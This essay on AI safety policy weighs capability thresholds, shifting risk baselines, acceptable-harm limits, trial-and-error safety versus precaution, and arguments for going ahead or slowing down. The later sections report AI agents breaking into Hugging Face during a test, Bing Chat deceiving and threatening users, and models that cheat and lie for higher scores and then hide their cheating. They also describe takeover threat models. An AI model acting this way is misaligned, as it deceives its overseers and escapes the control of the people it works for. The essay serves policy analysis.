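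Companies also leave out well-known dangers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* compared published policies in January 2026 and found that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk of cyberattacks but had set no threshold for it. xAI had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and relied on its model to refuse harmful requests about hacking.

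In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI, found deeper gaps in the first version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. The policy counted only catastrophes that a model caused directly, so it left out indirect routes to disaster, such as an AI arms race that makes war between countries more likely. It also assessed each model separately, although an attacker can use several.

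Two models that each pass a safety threshold can exceed it when used together. In a hypothetical attack with two steps, model A completes the first step 90% of the time and the second 5% of the time, and model B's rates are the reverse. If the steps are independent, either model alone completes the attack 4.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.05), which is below a threshold of 10%. An attacker who uses A for the first step and B for the second succeeds 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90).

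Testing can't make the list complete. Kasirzadeh notes that a model can receive too many different inputs for anyone to try them all. Companies rely heavily on red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses, but the specialists find only what they have the skill and imagination to look for. Larger models may also have capabilities their developers didn't expect. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that dangerous capabilities emerge as systems grow, "which makes them difficult to predict and control". That comment is only an opinion, but a list written before a model exists is especially likely to miss unexpected capabilities.

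Supporters of thresholds can reply that a rule about a known danger is worth having even if other dangers exist. A building code that deals with fire is useful even in a town that also floods. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) makes a similar case that lawmakers can write rules against specific, observable failures without first settling whether a superintelligent machine is coming. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. About two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce harm, and very few dealt explicitly with human extinction, so lawmakers have plenty of ordinary failures to work on.

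Protecting against dangers nobody has listed requires precautions that don't depend on knowing what those dangers are. Kasirzadeh (2024) suggests releasing the most advanced systems in stages, starting in a small, tightly controlled setting and widening access only after an evaluation at each stage. This helps even if a company can't predict what will go wrong, because fewer people will be using the system when something does. Staged release works less well for harms that develop slowly or appear only at a large scale. For example, addiction to AI, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for, might not show up in a month-long trial with a few hundred users.

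The list of published thresholds is incomplete, so no one should call a model safe just because it falls below all of them.

### A baseline that rises with each release

Companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, which is reasonable for a single decision. If criminals already have an equally good tool, holding back another one protects nobody. This becomes a problem when companies repeat the comparison for each new model and the existing tool is always the previous model.

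In the hypothetical example, criminals without AI succeed 2% of the time and do $200 million of damage a year. Suppose the regulator replaces the $1 billion limit with a rule that allows any model that adds no more than $100 million a year to the damage possible with existing models. Each new model raises the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, which adds $90 million, so each one passes. After eight releases, criminals succeed 9.2% of the time and do $920 million of damage. The ninth release raises the total to $1.01 billion, about five times the original figure and over the old limit, even though every model complied with the new rule.

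Some published thresholds could become harder to reach as AI improves. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that Amazon's cyber threshold counts only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Last year's models are now publicly available tools, so read literally, the threshold requires more capability from this year's model. Meta compares the cost of some AI-assisted crimes with the black-market price of the same service. If criminals use AI to cut their prices, a new model has to make the crime cheaper still to stand out.

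Anthropic's first policy had a stranger version of the problem, because it defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and a terrorist uses one for an attack he would otherwise have carried out with the other. Taken literally, the definition would not cover the attack, because it would have happened without the model he used.

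Competition can raise the baseline faster. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a 2025 change to OpenAI's framework lets it loosen its safeguards once a rival has released a dangerous model without them. This is logical in terms of marginal risk, because OpenAI's caution does less good once a similar system is on the market. But if every company had such a rule, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

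People who think the worry is overblown can point to past alarms. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker recalls that Sam Altman thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was too dangerous to release, and says it now seems like "a quaint memory". GPT-2 is fair evidence that people can set a safety limit much too low, but we can learn little from it about the total risk from all later models. Someone who judges each model against the one before it will never add up those risks.

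The obvious solution is to keep the baseline from moving. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research already compares progress with a fixed year, 2024. A regulator could also keep the marginal risk test and restore the $1 billion limit on the total, so that the ninth model would fail.

Both repairs have drawbacks. By 2030, a comparison with 2024 will mix the effects of AI with those of every other change in crime and security. A limit on the total risk may be unfair, because the ninth company adds no more risk than each of the others did and is refused only because it came last. To avoid this, someone would have to divide the permitted risk among the companies, or make all of them tighten their safeguards as the total rises. No company can impose this on its rivals, so it would require an authority over the whole industry.

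### Nobody has decided how much harm is acceptable

There is no such authority, and safety engineers have criticised AI companies for carrying on as if none were needed. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that society must first answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" by settling how much risk it will bear in return for a technology's benefits. Engineers can then show whether a system stays within that limit. AI companies publish safety assessments although no society has agreed on such a limit. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism", because the companies use engineering terms such as "safety case" without the agreed limit that a safety case is meant to address.

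Their model is nuclear power. Chauncey Starr recommended that its risk to the public should never exceed the risks people accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim for about a hundredth of the lowest risk from natural hazards. An engineer can calculate whether a reactor design meets a standard like that. Starr also thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends once he has measured the risk, because the public does not simply add up harms. Most people think it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the number of days is the same, and engineers cannot calculate how much worse it is.

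Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military uses of AI, also reject the popular shortcut of calling a system safe enough if it performs as well as the average human. AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a system that matches human performance on average can still have much worse failures.

The criticism dates from April 2025, and new laws have addressed only a small part of it. The definitions of catastrophic risk in California and New York specify how large a harm has to be, but not what probability of it is acceptable. A company can use them without saying whether it would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of such an event or only one in ten million. The size threshold is also arbitrary. Anthropic's first policy used thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the dollar figure is at least a hundred times the $1 billion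 in the Californian law. Kasirzadeh asks what would justify choosing 10,000 deaths over 100,000, and warns that a company could argue for a higher figure to put its own system in a lower risk category.

Khlaaf and Myers West make the nuclear precedent sound simpler than it was. American officials licensed reactors for decades before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. This history is good evidence that a society can agree on a numerical safety goal, but not that it can do so quickly. Reactors also have one purpose and far fewer ways to fail than AI systems do.

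Khlaaf has made a related complaint about people who predict catastrophe. According to the AI Now Institute's list of its press coverage, she told CNN in September 2026 that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove. In the WIRED panel that November, Mediafax reports, she said that people often discuss extinction risk without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers, such as using current AI models to operate nuclear systems, need rigorous assessment. That standard of evidence would be a problem for both a company that calls its model safe enough and a critic who says it will kill everyone.

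Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said 10% to 20%, and added that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess". These are guesses about how probable the harm is. How much harm is acceptable is a separate question, but in practice the two disagreements make each other harder to resolve, because someone who thinks the danger is close to zero has little reason to negotiate a limit on it.

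Hooker says that when a few large companies call for a slowdown, they assume that they may dictate the pace and that everyone else should accept it. She expects this to result in unequal access. Her objection applies equally to a few companies deciding what is safe enough to release.

The best reply is that people who disagree about the right limit may still agree about the extremes. The British and Swiss limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people are very far apart, but neither country would allow a yearly chance of one in a hundred. Similarly, countries disagree about whether the motorway speed limit should be 110 or 130 kilometres an hour, but they would all stop someone driving at 300. A government could therefore start with a loose limit that almost everybody accepts and tighten it later. A loose limit would decide only the clear cases, and regulators would need better risk estimates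 than the ones above to know which cases are clear.

Governments can also create the missing authority, so this is the only argument against naming a safe level that a political decision could remove. Khlaaf argued in *Nature* in September 2026 that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do. Kasirzadeh proposes international working groups that would include ethicists and economists as well as AI researchers and would have to publish their reasons for any figure.

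### From a missing threshold to a decision

Even if the critics are right that nobody can name a safe level, it takes a further premise to conclude that development should go ahead, as some people do, or that it should slow down, as others do.

The premise may be about the burden of proof. Kasirzadeh suggests applying the precautionary principle to the most advanced systems until evaluations improve. Under this principle, if people suspect that an activity could cause severe harm and scientists have not agreed that it is safe, those who want to go ahead must first show that it is not harmful. A developer who cannot show this has to wait. Under the opposite rule, a developer may carry on until those who want to restrict the activity show that it is harmful. Without a threshold, neither side can prove its case, so the choice of rule decides whether the developer may go ahead.

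People can also compare the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose a year's delay would cost $500 billion in lost benefits but give researchers time to prevent a disaster costing $50 trillion. Delay is worth it if the chance of that disaster is above 1% ($500 billion ÷ $50 trillion). Two people who agree that nobody knows a safe level of capability may therefore still disagree about whether to wait. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% expects to lose $50 billion by going ahead and would go ahead. Someone who puts it at 5% expects to lose $2.5 trillion and would wait.

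Someone who argues for going ahead because no capability level can be named as safe must also assume that harms will appear while they are still small enough to deal with, or that delay would do more harm than it prevents. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, offers some support for the first assumption, saying that economic incentives have kept the expected losses from everyday cyberattacks manageable. But it adds that markets are bad at pricing extreme losses, and that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not cover severe attacks backed by states. wolajacy's forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) makes the second assumption, saying that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

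Anyone who argues for slowing down has to assume that the worst harms could be too large to undo, and that waiting would make them less likely without sacrificing too much. Grace (2026) takes a very strong position on how much would be sacrificed. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she considers the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with the stakes of regulating it too little.

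These two writers disagree largely because they expect different things to happen after a pause. wolajacy thinks that investors would be scared off and that development would be hard to restart. Grace sees little risk that development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that would do them so much good.

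## The case for going ahead and dealing with harms as they appear

Many people who want AI development to go ahead accept that AI can do harm. They think people mostly discover what is safe by using a technology, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it, so they do not expect anyone to name a safe level of capability in advance.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out this theory at length in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He wrote about chemicals, nuclear power and accident law, but writers on AI policy still use his arguments.

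### Safety by trial and error

Wildavsky compares two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of the book, gives a medical example of each. A government that forbids the sale of a drug is anticipating harm, while an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases is resilient.

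Wildavsky mainly attacks a rule he calls "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new until they have shown that it will do no harm. He had already criticized it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at Three Mile Island. The rule cuts off the experience people need to learn what is safe. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and engineers correct the faults as users run into them. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have been allowed under this rule. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because there is always another hypothetical harm to rule out.

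Suppose a new product has an unforeseen fault that injures one user in 10,000. In a trial with 500 people, there is only about a 5% chance that anyone is hurt. If the company sells the product to 50,000 people, it can expect about five injuries and is almost certain to find out about the fault. If it sells to a million people at once, it can expect about 100 injuries and learns little more than it would have from the first five.

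The example shows why some faults come to light only in use, and why it makes sense to release a product step by step. Wildavsky wanted people to sample the unknown "in small doses". Kasirzadeh's proposal to release advanced AI systems in stages works similarly, although she recommends it as a precaution. The same reasoning applies to a series of models. If each one is only slightly more capable than the last, people meet the new problems a few at a time, rather than all at once as they would if a company held back several generations and then released the latest.

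Wildavsky's second argument is that preventing one harm often causes another, because the same things that endanger people also protect them. Banning a drug spares patients its side effects but denies them the cure. He therefore judged a policy by its net benefit rather than by whether it could do any harm. He counted lost wealth as a harm because richer people tend to live longer. In *Risk and Safety*, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

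That estimate is easy to apply too broadly. In his 1988 review of *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman accepts that rich societies are safer on average but doubts that more wealth always makes an already rich society safer. Utah was poorer than Nevada at the time but had a much higher life expectancy. The link between wealth and safety is therefore a better argument for economic growth in poor countries than for releasing another AI model in rich ones.

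The third argument is that general preparation helps even with dangers nobody listed in advance. Money, knowledge, good organisation and reliable communications are useful in almost any emergency. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week can survive a cyberattack, a power cut or a botched software update, whether or not anyone predicted it. A capability threshold for cyberattacks would help only with the cyberattack.

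Wildavsky also thought that a society stays stable only if its parts are free to take risks and sometimes fail, which he called the rule of sacrifice. The sociologist James Short, in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), accepted much of the argument but objected that it covers only society's total gains and losses. The people an error harms are often not the ones who benefit from the experiment, and they may take little comfort in what society learns. People also have to record errors to learn from them. Short added that scientists discovered many hazards through research and careful monitoring of public health, which required governments to be more active than Wildavsky liked.

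### When Wildavsky preferred prevention

Wildavsky accepted that preventing harm in advance is sometimes better than resilience, but only under "rather strict conditions". People have to know what will happen, when, how to prevent it and how much prevention is needed, and then they have to act on that knowledge. According to Short, he favoured prevention only when both the prediction and the remedy were reliable. If people could predict a danger but did not know what to do about it, or knew what to do but not when, he still leaned towards resilience.

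He was a little more favorable to prevention in his 1979 letter. He wrote that the choice is how to balance the two strategies, and that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond. He would have guarded against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealt with the others as they came.

An earlier article, Wildavsky and Weiner's *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), contains an exception that matters more for AI. If a situation were so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, they wrote, people would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

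For AI, the strict conditions favour going ahead, because nobody can say when or how a catastrophe would happen, let alone how to prevent it reliably. But the 1978 exception favours prevention if people could not recover from a disaster, however poorly they can predict it. People can therefore cite Wildavsky on either side, depending on whether they think society could recover from an AI disaster.

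Writers who apply Wildavsky's work to AI do not always mention its exceptions. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses his principles to criticise SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It argues that a government committee cannot choose the right safety measures in advance, and that open-source AI is a "cornerstone" of safety because it lets parts of the system take risks. It doesn't discuss the cases in which Wildavsky would have chosen prevention, although a model that anyone can download is hard to withdraw if prevention turns out to have been needed.

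### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of this argument as applied to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world a great deal, but over decades. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies.

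Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that a more capable model does not affect society immediately. Somebody has to build a useful product with it, customers have to adopt the product, and companies have to reorganise their work around it. Electricity took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people put it to use, which gives employers, regulators and courts many chances to intervene. A sudden jump in capability would not worry Narayanan and Kapoor much, because building products, adopting them and reorganising work would still take time.

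The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this argument, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, when no customer was using them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the solution is to secure the tests properly, as Khlaaf said, and that this does not require limiting capability. But the incident still shows that a model can cause serious harm before any of the slow steps has begun.

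Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can do harm without the slow process of changing how an organisation works. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in May 2026 in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their answer to deliberate misuse is that defenders can use AI too and that society can strengthen its defences.

### Why they distrust estimates of catastrophe

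Comparing the losses from a delay with the expected losses from a disaster, as in the earlier example, requires a probability for the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for one. They recognise two ways to get a reliable probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a flush from the rules of the game. There is no record of similar AI catastrophes and no precise model of how one would happen, so forecasters can only offer personal judgement.

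Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the other numbers in the calculation are no more reliable. Nobody can say with confidence how much benefit people would lose if governments restricted AI, or even whether the restrictions would reduce the risk. Restrictions might increase it by keeping good tools from defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

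They call the danger of an AI system disastrously defying its users' intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help establish whether it is. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question.

This is a strong objection to anyone who presents a guess as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The astronomers had time to keep measuring because the possible impact was seven years away. Nobody has a comparable date for AI. Without a probability, a government is making a bet whether it goes ahead or waits. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that if they are mistaken, they will probably be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong.

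### Four ways to govern a new technology

If governments can't calculate the risk, they need a policy that doesn't depend on the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor take their answer from Marchant and Stevens, who described four approaches to governing emerging technologies. The table lists the main difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor see in applying each approach to AI.

| Approach | When it takes effect | Main difficulty with AI |
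|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | People cannot establish the risks well before release |
| Precaution | Before harm | The same, so a restriction may target the wrong danger |
| Liability | After harm | Victims may be unable to show what caused the harm, and the fear of lawsuits may discourage development |
| Resilience | People prepare beforehand and respond afterwards | Many organisations have to act, and governments have been slow to pay |

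Marchant and Stevens thought that the first two approaches suit AI poorly, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. They prefer resilience, but their version involves more preparation than "dealing with harms as they appear" suggests. It includes building defences before an attack and trying to make harm less likely after a shock, such as thieves publishing a powerful model.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce the uncertainty. Researchers have concentrated on what models can do and know very little about how criminals use them. The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, relies on news reports and so misses failures that journalists do not cover. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research and, where necessary, require companies to disclose how people use AI and how it fails. They also want officials to tell researchers what kinds of evidence, such as evidence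 of marginal risk, would help them make decisions.

Finally, they would judge every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce. This can favour either side of an argument. For example, outside researchers can study an open-weight model more freely, but a company can more easily watch how customers use a model kept on its own servers.

They sort their resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Does it help if AI becomes superintelligent? |
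|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building the ability to act | Research funding, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Yes |
| Practical defences and warnings | Early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open-weight releases, wide access for defenders, several competing regulators | It might make such a system harder to control |

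They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expect these to help whichever view of AI turns out to be right. The fourth depends on their own view being right, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and want governments to be more prepared to change course if AI develops differently. Changing course may be difficult, because a government that stops subsidising open-weight models still cannot collect the copies that people have already downloaded.

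Their defences mostly work at the point of attack rather than inside the model. A criminal who wants to steal passwords may ask a model for a persuasive email, and the model has no way to distinguish this from a request for marketing. A filter that catches fraudulent messages works whether a person or a model wrote them. In biology, the 2026 essay recommends better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking access to dangerous supplies. These measures would hinder a terrorist whether he learned his methods from a textbook or a chatbot.

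### The price of extraordinary measures

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the second essay in reply to Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought that AI was becoming dangerous in ways that justified "extraordinary" government action. They answered by describing three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

1. It is a precaution, taken before the harm has appeared.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals might misuse.
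3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

They treat these marks as matters of degree. An intervention with more of these marks needs a stronger justification, and a still stronger one if a milder measure would deal with the same risk. A law banning the release of any model above a capability threshold would have the first two marks, but it would lack the third if a legislature debated and passed it in the usual way.

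Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to every early measure. They place voluntary testing before release low on the scale and think it could give defenders time to prepare if done well. They call export controls on chips a "modest" intervention. In the guide, they describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that warns people when agents cross capability thresholds for large effects on the real world. A warning would prompt people to look for those effects, but it would not automatically trigger a halt.

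Kapoor and Narayanan oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Governments have spent decades on treaties, inspections and diplomacy to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and have sometimes come close to war over it. The scarcity of enriched uranium, which a bomb needs, made this easier. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. The basic techniques are widely known, and they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps control what researchers publish.

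They also cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals communicate in secret. The government imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The restrictions would have been expensive to keep, but this is only one example, and encryption is mainly a defensive tool. The nuclear case shows that governments sometimes consider a restriction worth decades of effort.

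Kapoor and Narayanan want heavy public investment in defences instead of restrictions. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often cannot afford good security, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose having experts use AI to test these organisations' systems and paying people who find and report flaws. They acknowledge that society did not adjust painlessly to computer worms and automated bug-finding tools, and they do not expect the adjustment to AI to go smoothly by itself.

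The plan's weak point is that much of this investment has not happened. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming", and blame a political system in which too many people can block a decision. They would reply that a government too disorganised to fund hospital security would also struggle to run a strict licensing system for AI. That is a fair point against licensing, but it also means that someone who wants to go ahead now cannot assume the defences will be ready.

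### Innovation without permission

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, bases his argument on the freedom to innovate rather than on public defences. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he defends "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to research and develop new AI capabilities, and contrasts it with the precautionary principle.

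Thierer thinks people easily overlook the harm precaution does because it consists largely of missed benefits, such as medicines nobody invented and jobs nobody created. Like Wildavsky, he argues that people learn by experimenting, so a regulator who prevents an experiment also prevents the learning. He says American regulation did this in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

Airliner manufacturers have learned a great deal from routine flying even though each design needs approval first, which suggests that requiring prior permission need not stop learning. The effect depends on how much a regulator demands and whether those demands allow enough use to learn from. If most careful manufacturers can satisfy a rule, it may only slow learning down, but learning stops if nobody can.

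Thierer accepts that precaution may be necessary for particular uses of AI that pose serious risks, such as widespread automated policing with facial recognition. Restricting these uses does not require anyone to decide how capable a model is allowed to be.

For global dangers, he relies on constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies, and on informal rules and norms. He rejects a world regulator and thinks pauses are futile because many countries would refuse to join. He also warns that sweeping restrictions could themselves create catastrophic risks by depriving people of technologies that would have protected them from other dangers. He would still give the government one large task, making sure the United States has the same AI capabilities as its adversaries.

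Narayanan and Kapoor want the government to spend money on protecting hospitals and schools, and they support transparency requirements and regulation of dangerous uses. They do not argue for a race to build more powerful models, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. A politician who quoted them in favour of full speed while cutting those protection programmes would be following only part of their advice.

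The two camps also have different reasons for discounting catastrophe. The AEI post quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and saw no reason to be especially impressed by it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody knows the probability. Someone who thinks a disaster is remote may see little point in preparing for it, but an unknown probability is a good reason to take some precautions.

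### Three assumptions that all versions share

*When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of Wildavsky's book, describes his free society as letting a danger "show its head" before committing to a response. This works only if the harm becomes visible and people can trace it to its cause and correct it in time. Wildavsky, Thierer, and Narayanan and Kapoor all rely on these assumptions to some extent.

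Narayanan and Kapoor give a good example of a fault discovered through use. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and sent doctors many false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the infection first. Real use exposed what testing had missed, as Wildavsky would have expected. But this was to the patients' detriment, and the fault was found only because somebody compared the predictions with what happened to them.

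AI's effects on society are harder to observe than a missed diagnosis. According to the guide, most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by cases of "AI psychosis", while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason to respond quickly instead of trusting predictions. It is equally a reason to invest in monitoring, because nobody can respond quickly to a harm they haven't noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that researchers know little about how criminals use AI, which suggests that it is not yet safe to assume deliberate misuse will be noticed.

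The second assumption holds much better for some products than for others. When a self-driving car hits someone, people usually know which company to blame. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a more cautious rival, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause both failures. But four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit it was not yet clear how much Tesla's aggressive approach would hurt the company.

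Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media companies' recommendation systems have done, so the companies have had less reason to change and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

Some versions of the argument depend more than others on tracing harm to its source. Courts need to know who caused an injury before they can award damages, and customers need to know before they can take their business elsewhere. Anyone who relies on lawsuits and competition to keep AI companies careful therefore depends heavily on the second assumption. Publicly funded defences can still do some good when nobody knows who is to blame. An email filter can block a fraudulent message without identifying the model that wrote it, and a bank can restore a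 stolen balance without that information.

The third assumption is that people can correct a harm before it becomes too large. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar warnings from AI systems. They imagine a robot that, when told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

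Dealing with harms as they appear works if a dangerous system misbehaves while it still has little power. People who fear AI takeover worry that a system will behave well until it has enough power to do as it likes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard this as an engineering problem. They think defenders have the advantage because defenders can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about this advantage, a system's success at small tasks would be weak evidence that people could trust it with large ones.

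Correcting a failure also takes help from people who have not suffered it themselves. Suppose each of ten hospitals has a 10% chance of losing its computers in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰), and a hospital in trouble can almost always send its patients to another. If all ten depend on the same AI model and fail only when it fails, the chance that all ten fail together is 10%.

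Narayanan and Kapoor use this kind of argument against restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a flaw in one model could then affect everyone who relied on it. But an unregulated market may also end up with a few models because most customers prefer them. Wildavsky saw the same danger in energy. He defended nuclear power in 1979, but added that he "would want to limit it" if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

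## The case for slowing down when no safe level can be named

The case for slowing down starts from an exception Wildavsky made for disasters from which people could not recover. Its supporters think that advanced AI could cause such a disaster, and that development should therefore slow or stop until someone can name a safe level of capability. Many do not claim to know that a disaster is coming. They argue that some mistakes are permanent, that people may not recognise the danger until the harm is done, and that anyone who exposes others to a risk should show that it is acceptable.

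### Irreversible harm and late evidence

Dealing with harms as they appear only works while people still have the power to deal with them. Hospitals could stop using Epic's sepsis tool when it turned out to miss most cases, but nobody could stop using AI systems after they had taken over. Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, discussed this danger in the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. In the text he published with Wiblin, he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military.

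Many very large harms are not permanent in this way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a calamity, but countries have recovered from wars and financial crises that cost more. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to act early against extinction or a permanent loss of control, but a much weaker one when the damage can be repaired.

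The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, say that this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. But a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each flight would still complete nine flights in a row 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Similarly, a few years of AI use without a catastrophe don't rule out a serious risk, especially since the next model will be more capable than those used so far.

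But Challenger's engineers had warnings before the disaster, so it isn't a case of evidence arriving only with the harm. AI may not be one either. Christiano thinks the break-in at Hugging Face went almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't come to see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. He says recent events in the field are roughly what he would expect shortly before something really bad. If he is right, people already have evidence but disagree about what it means.

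Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this more defensible version of the argument in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses the figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, to express that several basic disagreements about AI remain open, and he does not expect anyone to settle them in time to change course.

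Christiano adds a reason why the evidence could get worse as models improve. Current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A developer who then sees less cheating cannot be sure whether the model has stopped or now hides it better.

### When a demand for proof delays action

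Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to people who wanted evidence of harm before any strict regulation. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose SB 1047, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, 17 authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

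Casper and colleagues agree that policymakers need evidence, but they warn that a government that waits for it may never get it, because the people best placed to collect it often have reasons not to. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone sue them. A company that follows such advice will have fewer records of danger, however dangerous its product is.

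Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but models trained this way still show subtler biases in how they describe people. A government that acts only on measured harms will miss these biases.

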